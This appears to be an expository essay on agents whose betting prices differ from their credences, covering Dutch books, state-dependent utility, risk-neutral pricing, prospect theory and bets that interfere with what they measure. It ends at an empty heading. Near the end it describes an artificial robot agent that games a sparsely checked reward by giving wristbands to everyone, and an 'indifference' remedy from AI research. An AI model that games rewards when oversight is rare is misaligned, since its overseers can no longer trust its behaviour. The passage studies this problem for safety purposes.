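# Agents that act on a distorted probability distribution, and how bettors can exploit them

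## Bets, prices and probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the textbook account, an agent uses one set of probabilities both to predict events and to weigh its options. But an agent can also predict events with one set of probabilities and choose its actions as if it held another. It will then accept bets that, by its own predictions, lose money on average. Someone who knows this about the agent can profit by offering it those bets.

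### Probability, value and price

Probabilities are numbers from 0 to 1 that obey a few axioms. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives, which goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, no probability is negative, an event that covers every possibility has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens:

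P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 1/2, so the probability of a 1, given an odd number, is 1/3.

An agent's *credence* in an event is the probability it assigns to the event when it predicts, given all its evidence. This is also called its unconditional belief, because the agent supposes nothing beyond that evidence. To make choices, the agent also needs values. The *expected value* of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. *Probability as a Guide to Life* (Beebee and Papineau, 1997) gives a simple example. Alma puts up £2 against an opponent's £1, and the opponent takes the whole £3 if a coin lands heads. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, the opponent expects 1/2 × £2 − 1/2 × £1, a gain of 50p. The bet is worth taking for the opponent at any credence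 in heads above 1/3.

That sum values every pound equally, which is harmless for small amounts but wrong for large ones, because an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and under the textbook rule the agent should maximise expected utility rather than expected money.

Bets can be broken down into *tickets*, contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Alma's opponent in effect buys three heads tickets for £1, a third of a pound each. An agent's *fair price* for a ticket is the price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls this number the *betting quotient*, which is the amount the buyer loses if the event fails, divided by the total stake. Suppose an agent wants only money, values each unit of it equally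 and acts on its credences. If its credence in rain is 0.3, its fair price for a rain ticket is 0.3, because at that price it expects no gain from buying or selling.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined an agent's probability for an event as this price. Rabinowicz and Eriksson class the view as a kind of operationalism, which makes degrees of belief observable and measurable. But if the definition were right, no agent could act on probabilities other than its credences, because its bets would determine what its credences were. There are good reasons to resist the definition. An agent may bet to mislead others about its opinions. A large bet on sleeping well may keep the bettor awake. And the prize may lose its worth if the bet is won. The encyclopedia's entry on probability describes a man in Britain who, at the time of the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet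 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The price he paid is a poor guide to how likely he thought that was.

An agent's *acting probabilities* are the probabilities that would explain its choices if it were simply maximising its expected winnings. In the standard case they equal its credences, but they can differ.

### A fund manager and a crash

Consider a fund manager who thinks that the market will crash this year with probability 0.10. If the crash comes, his contract gives him a fixed sum. Otherwise it gives him a share of the fund's profit. A *bettor*, meaning the party who offers bets to the agent and tries to profit from it, now proposes a bet to him. The fund gains 1 if there is no crash and loses 100 if there is one. By the manager's own credence the fund's expected result is

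0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 100 = 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

He accepts anyway, because none of the fund's losses in a crash come out of his pay. This example is artificial, but real managers can face the same conflict of interest. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* concludes that option-like pay can give them a reason to ignore the risk of sudden falls.

The fund's bet is equivalent to selling 101 crash tickets for a total of 1. Without a crash, the fund keeps the 1. With a crash, it pays out 101 and loses 100 overall. Each ticket sells for slightly less than 0.01, but is worth 0.10 by the manager's credence. An observer who saw only the bet and assumed the manager was maximising the fund's expected winnings would infer that he put the probability of a crash below 1/101. This upper bound on his acting probability is less than a tenth of his credence. In terms of conditional probability,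 the manager chooses as though he had conditioned on there being no crash, in which case the bet is certain to gain 1.

An agent is *exploitable* if it accepts bets that lose, in expectation or for certain, by a stated measure of value. The manager is exploitable only if that measure is the fund's money, for which his bet is very bad. The bet costs him no pay in a crash and earns him some in every other year, so if his pay is all he wants, he has made no mistake about how to get it.

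Project Syndicate's *Hedge Funds the Sting Is in the Tail* describes a similar manager, Oz, who runs a $100 million hedge fund and has no talent for investing. He sells tickets that pay $1 if the S&P 500, an index of American shares, falls by more than 20 per cent within the year. The market price is ten cents, which the article assumes is correct. In nine years out of ten the tickets pay nothing, the fund returns 15.4 per cent before expenses, and Oz takes home more than $3 million. When the index does fall that far, his investors lose everything. The chance that he gets through five years without such a fall is nearly 60 per cent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

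Oz charges the market price for his tickets, so selling them does not by itself lower the fund's expected value. His investors suffer from the fees and from a risk they cannot see. The manager in the running example, by contrast, sells the same sort of ticket for a tenth of its worth. The five-year figure also applies to him. If a crash has a probability of 0.10 each year, independently of other years, an owner who watched him take the bet five years in a row would more likely than not see five small gains.

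### What "the correct probability" can mean

The manager's bet is bad according to his own credence. Whether it is also bad according to the correct probability depends on which of at least three senses of "correct" is meant.

A "correct" probability can be one that matches real frequencies. If markets crash in one year out of ten, then 0.10 is correct in this sense, and a forecaster whose credences match such frequencies is well calibrated. A known weakness of frequencies is that they depend on the class of cases one counts. A year of high share prices belongs both to the class of all years and to the class of years with high share prices, and crashes may be more common in the second class. Single events are also a problem, because a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

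Beebee and Papineau propose that the right probability for decisions is the objective probability of the outcome *relative to* what the agent knows about the set-up. Suppose Alma tosses a fair coin and covers it with her hand. The coin has already landed, so in one sense the probability of heads is already 1 or 0, but a bettor who has not looked should act on 1/2. Similarly, suppose a random process has decided whether a machine prints "heads" with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Anyone who cannot tell which kind of machine it is should also treat the probability of "heads" as 1/2.

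A "correct" probability can also mean the one the evidence supports, which is neither a frequency nor anyone's opinion. According to the encyclopedia's entry on probability, the philosopher Timothy Williamson points out that present evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even if everyone is irrationally certain of it, and that a proposed law of nature may be true but improbable on present evidence. Some philosophers doubt that such evidential probabilities exist. For the manager, the evidence would be the record of past markets and whatever he knows about this one.

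The remaining candidate is the agent's own credence. It is correct only in the weak sense that the agent itself supplies the standard, but it is the relevant standard when the complaint is that an agent acts against its own beliefs.

Beebee and Papineau describe Betty, who believes to degree 0.9 that ordinary coins will land heads and will stake large sums against small ones on it. She would pay 0.80 for a ticket that returns 1 on heads, expecting to gain 0.10, but with a fair coin she loses 0.30 per ticket on average. Beebee and Papineau still count her as subjectively rational, since she picks the actions that maximise her expected utility by her own probabilities. They add that she need not have any false beliefs in the ordinary sense, because she can be 0.9 confident of heads without believing that the coin has an objective 0.9 chance of heads.

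Betty acts on a mistaken belief about coins, so teaching her about them would correct her mistake. If the fund manager's credence of 0.10 in a crash matches the evidence and the frequency of crashes, his belief is correct, but he doesn't act on it. Teaching him about crashes wouldn't help, because he already has the right probability.

A manager who deceives his investors can be hard to tell from one who deceives himself. A manager of Betty's type, who sincerely put the probability of a crash at 0.005, would accept the same bet and expect the fund to gain about half a unit from it. Foster and Young (2007) say in *The Hedge Fund Game* that it is not particularly important which kind of deception a real manager is engaged in, because the result for the investors is the same. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to know what has gone wrong in the manager or how to correct it.

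The three standards matter to the bettor as well. Suppose the manager's credence is 0.10 but crashes come in only one year in twenty, and he sells a crash ticket for 0.08. By his own credence the fund loses 0.02 on average, but by the frequencies it gains 0.03, which the bettor loses. So an agent that bets against its own beliefs is profitable to bet with only if those beliefs are accurate enough that the price still favors the bettor.

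### Three ways to lose

The manager's bet loses in expectation, even though the fund ends up 1 better off in nine years out of ten. Whether such a bet counts as a losing one always depends on whose probabilities are used. Betty's purchases, for example, lose in expectation according to the frequencies, even though her credences imply that she should expect a gain.

An agent can nonetheless face an expected loss whatever the true state is. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani 2022) studies agents who update their credences by the usual rule but with a wrong model of how their evidence is produced. One of its cases is a variation on the Monty Hall game. Suppose, for illustration, that a prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant is assigned a door at random, and the host opens a losing door from the other two. A contestant who thinks the two closed doors are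 now equally likely to hide the prize will sell, for 0.55, a ticket that pays 1 if the prize is behind the other closed door. He expects to make 0.05. In fact the prize is behind that door two times in three, so he loses about 0.12 on average, wherever the prize is. On any single play he may still keep the 0.55.

A bettor can also be vulnerable to bets that can lose but cannot win. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity (2018)* gives an example. Someone has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be rainy, and also 0.5 that it will be rainy and hot. He sells for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buys for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. If the day is dry, or both rainy and hot, he breaks even. If it is rainy and cool, he loses £10. He is vulnerable because his two credences imply that a rainy, cool day has zero probability, though such days are possible. The philosopher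 Abner Shimony called being safe from such bets "coherence", but by the time of *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence (1968)*, which quotes his definition, many people called it "strict coherence".

The simplest case is an agent who has a credence of exactly 0 in something possible and is therefore willing to give away tickets on it. The fund manager is in a similar position for a different reason. Giving away a crash ticket doesn't affect his pay, whether or not the crash comes, so he has no personal reason to refuse. The fund can then lose money but cannot gain any. Unlike the agent with zero credence, who thinks the ticket is worthless, the manager thinks it is worth 0.10.

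Last, a *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together make it lose whatever happens. (Catonini and Lanzani also apply the term to their expected losses and call the sure kind "deterministic". The older usage covers only the sure kind.) If an agent's fair price is 0.10 for a ticket on a crash and 0.85 for a ticket on no crash, the bettor can buy both for 0.95. One of them must pay 1, so he gains 0.05 in either case, and he needs no view about markets. The agent's prices break the axioms, which require the two to add up to 1. By a standard theorem, any prices that break the axioms allow a Dutch book. Prices that satisfy the axioms are *coherent*. A *Dutch strategy* is a plan for offering bets over time that makes the agent lose whatever happens.

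The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books notes that the loss is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets, and that an agent can always decline to bet. Coherence gives an agent only modest protection. Betty's prices of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails are coherent, so no one can make a Dutch book against her on a single toss, but a bettor can still sell her heads tickets at 0.80 until her money runs out.

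## Reading the probabilities an agent acts on from its bets

A bettor who wants to profit from an agent's acting probabilities has to find out what they are, and the agent may be unable or unwilling to say. The obvious method is to offer it bets. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey called this the old-established way of measuring belief. He thought it fundamentally sound but inexact, partly because money has diminishing value and partly because some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) say that de Finetti wavered between his 1937 definition of beliefs in terms of betting prices and the more modest view that prices only measure beliefs. On the modest view, a price can measure a belief inaccurately, and it is hard to tell when this happens.

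### Finding the prices

A farmer says that the coming summer will be either dry or wet and that the two are equally likely. A bettor offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the summer is dry. She buys eagerly at 50p, but at 80p she would only sell. She buys at 60p and sells at 70p, and after a few more offers the bettor finds that she is willing to buy or sell at about 67p. Her fair price for a dry ticket is 2/3 of a pound. The same procedure with wet tickets gives 1/3.

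Haggling can spoil this, since a buyer who hopes for a better offer will hide how much she would pay. Economists often avoid this problem with a random draw. The farmer names the highest price she would pay, and the bettor draws a random price between 0 and £1. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the ticket at the drawn price. She does best to name exactly what the ticket is worth to her. If she values it at 67p but names 80p, she may have to pay 75p, and if she names 50p, she may miss the chance to buy it at 60p.

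The bettor then checks that the prices add up. The farmer's prices do, because 2/3 and 1/3 sum to 1. With more than two events, he would also price combinations, such as "dry or average", and compare each price with the sum of the prices of its parts. If the prices fail the check, no single set of acting probabilities explains them.

An agent whose bets break the probability axioms may still be betting in line with its beliefs, because the beliefs may break the axioms too. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple arithmetic, and the axioms require an agent to be certain of whatever follows from things it is certain of. Someone who would pay only 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if that answer is right violates the axioms, but 10p may accurately reflect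 how confident she is.

An agent's prices can also satisfy the probability axioms when her degrees of belief do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an agent who must post a price on a claim that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, while an opponent decides whether to buy or sell. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she may do better to guess and post 0 or 1, even though her evidence may still support a middling degree of confidence. Her price might then satisfy the axioms, but it would be a poor guide to what she believes.

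The last step is to compare the prices with the agent's predictions. The farmer predicts a dry summer with probability 1/2 and bets as if the probability were 2/3. Her bets are consistent with her beliefs, although she appears to be betting against them.

### Credence multiplied by the value of money

In a dry summer the farmer's crops fail and she is short of money. Suppose an extra pound is then worth twice as much to her as in a wet summer. A ticket that pays a pound in a dry summer gives her the money when she needs it most, so she has good reason to pay more than 50p for it.

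The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let p(s) be her credence in state s, and let m(s) be the value to her of an extra pound in that state. If she buys a small ticket on s at price q, she gains 1 − q in state s and loses q in every other state. Her expected utility changes by

p(s)m(s) × (1 − q) − q × (the sum of p(t)m(t) over all other states t),

which simplifies to p(s)m(s) − q × (the sum of p(t)m(t) over all states). She is equally willing to buy or sell when this is zero. Her fair price, and so her acting probability for s, is therefore

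q(s) = p(s)m(s) / (the sum of p(t)m(t) over all states t).

For the farmer this gives (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/1.5 = 2/3. With only two states, you can instead multiply the odds she believes in by the ratio of the two values of money. Even odds times 2 gives 2 to 1.

Acting probabilities that arise in this way always add up to 1, so the bettor cannot detect them with his check. He also cannot work out the credence from the price. A neighbour who thinks a dry summer has probability 2/3, and who values money equally in both states, would quote the same prices. A seller of garden furniture would also quote them if he had a credence of 0.8 in a dry summer and half as much use for an extra pound when one comes (0.4/0.6 = 2/3). If money had no value in some state, the acting probability of that state would be 0 at any credence below 1.

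In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician L. J. Savage set out axioms for an agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state. He proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. An observer can then learn which of two events the agent thinks more likely by offering the same prize for either and letting the agent choose which to bet on. This works only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event happens.

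Savage's axioms don't guarantee that. Suppose p and u are the agent's true probabilities and utilities, and take any other probabilities p′ that are above zero in the same states. Now define new utilities by

u′(x in s) = u(x in s) × p(s)/p′(s).

In each state p′ times u′ equals p times u, so every act has the same expected utility on both descriptions, and no choice the agent makes can be evidence for one over the other. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms within Savage's framework for agents whose preferences depend on the event, but the resulting subjective probabilities are not unique. They need an economic argument to select one distribution.

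The acting probability also depends on the currency of the bet. Suppose a sack of grain sells for £20 in a dry summer and £10 in a wet one, and the bettor quotes and settles all his tickets in sacks. To the farmer, an extra sack is worth 20 × 2 = 40 in a dry summer and 10 × 1 = 10 in a wet one, so her fair price for a ticket that pays one sack if the summer is dry is 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8 of a sack. Her opinion about the weather has not changed. Her prices are coherent in either currency, but neither price equals her credence.

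Paying for forecasts instead of selling tickets does not help. Under one common scheme, the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster who reports probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected payment changes at the rate 2(p − r) as she raises r, so it is highest when r = p. But the farmer gives the dry-summer payment double weight, so her best report is again 2/3. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that such distortions can come from stakes the expert already has in the events, as well as from the payments for the forecast. (The same three had drawn attention to state-dependent utility in 1990.) The bettor should compare the farmer's prices with predictions the farmer isn't paid for. She has less reason to shade those, though also less reason to think hard about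 them.

In finance, the product of credence and the value of money is called the *risk-neutral probability*. It is the probability at which an investor who valued every pound equally would find the market price fair. Suppose everyone in a market puts the chance of a recession at 0.06, and an extra pound is worth about 1.74 times as much to them in a recession as otherwise. Leaving interest aside, a ticket that pays £1 in a recession will sell for about £0.10. Someone who read that price as the investors' forecast would overestimate the chance they give a recession by two thirds.

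The decision theorist Robert Nau, announcing his book *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, defends de Finetti's use of monetary bets as a measuring device. He thinks state-dependent utility only changes the units of the results, from personal probabilities to risk-neutral ones, and he sees no need to separate probabilities from utilities. A bettor can agree if he only wants to know which small bets the farmer will accept, since 2/3 is enough to determine that. But anyone who accuses her of betting against her own beliefs has to know what those beliefs are, which requires separating her probabilities from her utilities.

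### Why insurance is not exploitation

The most common bet of this kind is an insurance policy. Suppose a homeowner has £250,000, including a house worth £200,000, and puts the probability that it burns down this year at 0.01. Her expected loss is £2,000, and she pays £2,600 for full cover, so insuring the house lowers her expected wealth by £600 a year. Almost every insurance policy costs its buyer money in expectation, so this doesn't make her exploitable in any interesting sense.

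Suppose her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, so that an extra pound is worth 1 divided by her wealth. If she were uninsured, a fire would leave her with £50,000, and an extra pound would then be worth five times as much to her as it is with the house standing. By the formula, her fair price for a small ticket on a fire would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.99), or about 0.048, which is nearly five times her credence. Going without insurance is as good for her as having about £246,000 for certain. The policy guarantees her £247,400, so it makes her about £1,400 better off, and the insurer expects to make £600 before its costs.

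Both sides expect to gain, and neither has to be wrong about how likely a fire is. The homeowner is exploitable only if we measure value by her expected money, which she is not trying to maximise.

The amount she will overpay is also limited. If the insurer sold cover in £1 units at the same 1.3p each, she would stop after buying about £142,000, because an extra pound after a fire would then be worth only about 1.3 times as much to her as an extra pound without one. If she had full cover, her wealth would be the same with or without a fire, and her fair price for a further fire ticket would fall to 0.01.

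The bettor can test for this by insuring the homeowner before asking for her prices. If she still offers 0.048 for a ticket on a fire, something other than her stake in the house must explain it. He can also ask her to price a ticket on a fire at a stranger's house that is equally likely to burn. With the farmer, he can buy the crop in advance for a fixed sum and see whether her price for a dry ticket drops to 1/2.

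These tests are good evidence but not proof. They assume that only wealth affects how much she values money, but a homeless family might need money for reasons no policy covers. Savage's problem also remains, because someone could still rescale her probabilities and utilities after the test.

### Mistakes, large stakes and distorted weights

If a gap remains after these tests, the simplest remaining explanation is mistaken belief. Betty pays too much for heads tickets, but her prices match her credence of 0.9 in heads, which a bettor can learn by asking her. If he shows her the results of a few hundred tosses, both her prediction and her price should change. If an agent's prediction improves but its price stays the same, its beliefs about the coin did not cause the gap.

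The effect of risk aversion on an agent's prices depends on the size of the bet. An agent with £1,000, a credence of 1/2 in heads and the homeowner's logarithmic utility will pay at most £382 for a ticket that returns £1,000 on heads, and will sell such a ticket for no less than £618. An observer would infer an acting probability of 0.38 from its purchases alone, or 0.62 from its sales alone. But if the ticket returns £1, both prices are within 0.02p of 50p. The bettor should therefore repeat his offers with smaller stakes. The farmer's price of 2/3 would not change, because it depends on her fields and not on the size of the bet.

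Risk aversion also distorts paid forecasts. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970, for particular utility functions, that a risk-averse forecaster paid by the quadratic rule reports probabilities close to uniform, while a risk-seeking one reports very sharp probabilities. A near-uniform forecast may therefore reflect the forecaster's attitude to money more than the evidence.

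Small stakes do not help with an agent that distorts the probabilities themselves. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from the 1970s onwards, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* instead of its probability. The weights exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

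w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and for gains they estimated γ at 0.61. For a chance of 1 in 100, p^γ is about 0.060 and the denominator is about 1.090, so w(0.01) is about 0.055. Someone with these weights, who valued every pound equally, would pay 5.5p for a £1 ticket that is worth 1p on average. The same formula gives a probability of 0.99 a weight of only 0.912.

*Rank-dependent utility* applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If the outcomes from best to worst have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the weight of the i-th outcome is

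w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

These weights always add up to 1, but the weight of an event now depends on whether it is good or bad for the agent. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn of 100, of which one is black. Drawing black is the best outcome for the agent if it has bought a ticket on black, and then has weight 0.055, but it is the worst outcome if the agent has sold the ticket, and then has weight 1 − 0.912 = 0.088. So the agent buys at up to 5.5p and sells at no less than 8.8p, even for tiny stakes, and once again has no fair price for the ticket.

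Diecidue and Wakker (2002) prove that rank-dependent models satisfy a weakened version of de Finetti's ban on Dutch books, and that this condition characterises the models when payments are in units of utility. The weakened ban covers only *comonotonic* bets, which rank the states in the same order, so none offsets another. It does not cover a combination of tickets on black and not-black, because those tickets rank the states in opposite orders.

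*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if credences are whatever plays the role of credences in guiding choice, then a person's decision weights are her credences. On this reading, she acts on her beliefs, but they don't match a chance she has been told about. Alternatively, she believes the chance is, say, 0.01 but gives the outcome more weight than that when she chooses. Some theorists reject both descriptions and say that she has ordinary credences and cares about risk or fairness.

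The evidence is mixed. The textbook reports that people's weights tend to be closer to the known probabilities when they have experienced them as frequencies in repeated trials than when they have been told them in words. This supports the first reading, that the weights reflect beliefs, at least in part, because experience should correct a belief. The bettor can also test this by letting the agent watch several hundred draws from the urn before asking for a price.

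One of the textbook's examples shows how hard it is to isolate a single cause of a choice. People prefer a settlement of £90,000 to a trial in which they have a 99 per cent chance of £100,000. The textbook suggests a weight of 0.95 for such a probability. At that weight, the trial would still be worth £95,000 to someone who valued every pound equally, so the diminishing value of money must also contribute to the choice.

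### Unknown odds

Some agents dislike bets whose odds they don't know. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather have £1,000 if a ball drawn at random is red than £1,000 if it is green. But they would also rather have £1,000 if it is green or blue than £1,000 if it is red or blue.

No set of probabilities explains both choices for someone who only wants the money. Preferring red to green implies that green is less likely than red. Preferring "green or blue" to "red or blue" implies that green is *more* likely than red, since blue wins either way. Such a person might pay 0.28 for a ticket on green, 0.28 for one on blue and 0.67 for one on "green or blue". The bettor can detect this by checking whether her prices add up, because the two separate tickets total only 0.56. To confirm the cause,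 he can reveal that the urn holds 100 balls of each colour. If her price for green then rises to 1/3, it was lower before because she didn't know the odds.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that people may have come to value choosing bets with known odds for its own sake, because known odds save them the effort of working out what their evidence supports. If so, £1,000 from a bet on red is a slightly better outcome for them than £1,000 from a bet on green, and it isn't irrational for them to prefer the bet on red.

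Alternatively, the person may not have a single credence in green. Models of *imprecise* credence represent such a person by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. A permissive rule then lets her accept or refuse any bet that looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. In the textbook's example, one bet wins £1.40 if a hypothesis is true and loses £1 if it is false, and another does the reverse. She may refuse each bet, in which case she loses nothing to a bettor but misses the certain 40p gain from taking both.

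### Bets that change what they measure

So far we have assumed that the bet does not affect the event. Ramsey saw that this assumption could fail, and compared offering a bet to introducing an electric charge that disturbs the field it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the interference problem and argue that it is more serious than the usual objections to inferring probabilities from bets.

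The disturbance is largest when the event is under the agent's control. Suppose Anna would rather stay in tomorrow than go swimming, and that the difference is worth £10 to her. The bettor offers to sell her a ticket for £15 that pays £20 if she swims. She refuses, because the net gain of £5 is less than the £10 that staying in is worth to her. He then offers a £200 ticket for £150. The price per pound of payout is the same, but the gain is now £50, so she buys the ticket and goes swimming. If he had instead offered to buy that ticket from her for £150, she would have sold it and stayed at home. She would also take either side at £120. The procedure is supposed to find the one price at which she will both buy and sell, but Anna has a range of them.

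The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn used an argument of this sort to defend the view that agents have no probabilities for the acts they are deliberating about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the argument would also rule out probabilities for almost all of a person's future acts, because a large enough bet can influence almost any of them. Yet people surely have degrees of belief about what they will do next year.

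Offering a bet can also affect the agent's price by giving it information. If the bookmaker may know more than the agent, his offer to sell a ticket suggests that the ticket is worth less than the agent thought, and his offer to buy one suggests that it is worth more. There may then be no price at which the agent will both buy and sell. This is a problem for a bettor who wants to measure the agent's credence before the offer, although Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb have argued that it is harmless because the price still matches the agent's credence after hearing the offer. An offer can also distort the price without changing the agent's credence. Suppose a bookmaker insists that the agent agree to a bet before learning which side it must take. He has given no hint about which way the event will go, but a sensible agent will refuse odds it would otherwise call fair, because it suspects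 that he will choose the winning side for himself. Drawing the price and the side at random removes most of this suspicion, but it does not solve the problem in the case of Anna and the swimming pool.

It is less clear what an agent should do when accepting a bet is itself evidence about the bet's outcome. For example, someone who is confident that he is not a gambler might be offered a bet that he isn't one. Taking the bet would be some evidence that he is. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, he should take this into account. Under causal decision theory, which considers only what the act would cause, he should bet according to his original credence, because one bet would not make him a gambler.

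Rabinowicz and Eriksson side with the causal theory and give a rough rule for when a bet on A is acceptable. The price per pound of stake must be no higher than the agent's credence, supposing it has the opportunity to bet, that A *would* be true if it bet. That credence equals the agent's credence in A only if betting has no effect on A and having the opportunity is no evidence about A.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that there is no range of events for which the betting method is safe, because in principle the offer of a bet can give the agent information about anything. They are therefore not persuaded by the defence, which supporters of the method might offer, that it is like a thermometer, still useful within its range.

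A bettor can often learn a lot by also asking the agent how likely it thinks the event would be if it took the bet. Suppose a man predicts with probability 0.8 that he will be happy next week but will pay only 0.60 for a ticket on it. If he says that worrying about the bet would lower the probability to 0.6, his price matches his beliefs. If he says that the bet wouldn't affect his mood, and the stakes are small, the 0.20 gap still needs an explanation.

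## Why an agent accepts bets that are bad by its own beliefs

The farmer overpaid for dry-summer tickets because a pound was worth more to her in a dry summer. The fund manager is at the opposite extreme, because the fund's gains and losses in a crash don't matter to him at all. He therefore acts as if a crash could not happen, although he gives it a probability of 0.10.

### Utility that does not vary if an event happens

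Let Z be an event whose probability the agent cannot change, and suppose that whenever Z happens the agent gets the same utility c, whatever it chose. The expected utility of an act a has two parts:

EU(a) = P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E(U given not Z and a).

The first part is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. In the second part, P(not Z) is also the same for every act. As long as P(not Z) is above zero, the agent therefore ranks acts by their expected utility on the supposition that Z does not happen. The agent uses its honest credence in Z throughout, but that credence doesn't affect the ranking.

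Suppose the manager's share of the profit is 20 per cent. Without a crash, the bet adds 1 to the fund and 0.2 to his pay. In a crash, it adds nothing to his pay. He therefore expects to gain 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 by accepting. If his credence in a crash rose to 0.99, he would still accept, though he would expect to gain only 0.002. His credence changes how much the bet is worth to him, but not whether he wants it. The size of the fund's loss doesn't matter to him either, so he would take the same bet if the fund stood to lose a million instead of 100.

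This result depends on his pay in a crash being completely fixed. If he had to bear a fraction r of the fund's loss, his expected gain would be 0.18 − 0.10 × 100 × r, which falls to zero when r is 1.8 per cent. If the possible loss were a million, bearing about two millionths of it would be enough to make him refuse the bet. An agent that cares only slightly about what happens in a crash therefore has a very low acting probability for a crash, but a bettor can't get the agent to accept unlimited losses.

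The distortion also affects the probabilities he uses for events correlated with Z. Suppose the manager gives a recession a probability of 0.20, and a crash a probability of 0.40 in a recession and 0.025 otherwise, which makes the overall probability of a crash 0.10. The probability of a recession without a crash is 0.12, so the probability of a recession given no crash is 0.12/0.90, or about 0.133. He will therefore have the fund sell recession tickets at 0.14 each, although by his own credence they are worth 0.20. A bettor can profit from this without offering any bet on a crash.

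### Effective disbelief

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this behaviour *effective disbelief*. The agent behaves as if an event could never happen, while still assigning it a positive credence. The paper studies artificial agents that choose a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after any history of actions and observations, to maximise a reward that depends on the complete history. An event is *unriggable* if, at every point in the agent's history, the event's probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. By Theorem 13, if an event Z is unriggable, an agent that maximises a reward R and acts as if Z were impossible behaves the same as an agent with ordinary probabilities whose reward is a constant c if Z happens and R if it doesn't.

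To prove it, they first take an agent that really disbelieves in Z. It strikes out every history in which Z happens and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The value it gives to a policy π is

V₁(π) = (the sum of R(h) × P(h and not Z, given π) over all histories h) / P(not Z).

The other agent keeps its ordinary probabilities and receives c if Z happens. The value it gives to the same policy is

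V₂(π) = c × P(Z) + (the sum of R(h) × P(h and not Z, given π) over all histories h).

The same sum appears in both lines, so V₂(π) = c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × V₁(π). Since Z is unriggable, the policy does not affect P(Z) or P(not Z), so both agents rank all policies in the same order.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. A second agent is unsure how the coin will land, but gets a fixed reward if it lands heads. It is just as willing to bet on tails at any odds, because no bet changes its reward when the coin lands heads.

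When the agents learn that the coin has landed heads, the first has no probabilities left to reason with, because it had ruled out every history in which this happens (in the formula, it would have to divide by zero). The second always treated heads as a real possibility, so it learns the result in the ordinary way, though it then has no preference among its remaining options.

Designers may want effective disbelief because it can make an agent take an unlikely event seriously. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's looks suggest the right age group two times in three. The robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for serving someone without one or for asking for identification. One customer in a hundred has to show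 identification to a human, who corrects any wrong decision about the wristband and fines the robot 1 for it. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because its expected reward is then 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to customers who look old enough.

The remedy is to set the robot's reward to zero whenever the human does not check. The robot still predicts a check with probability 0.01, but acts as if a check were certain. For a customer who looks old enough, giving a wristband is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and withholding it is worth nothing. For one who looks too young, giving a wristband is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. So the robot now gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough.

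The same robot would accept very bad bets. Suppose a bettor offers it a bet that adds 1 to its original reward if the human checks the next customer and subtracts 1,000 if not. The robot would accept, even though by its own credence and that original reward the bet is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −989.99.

### Indifference to an explosion

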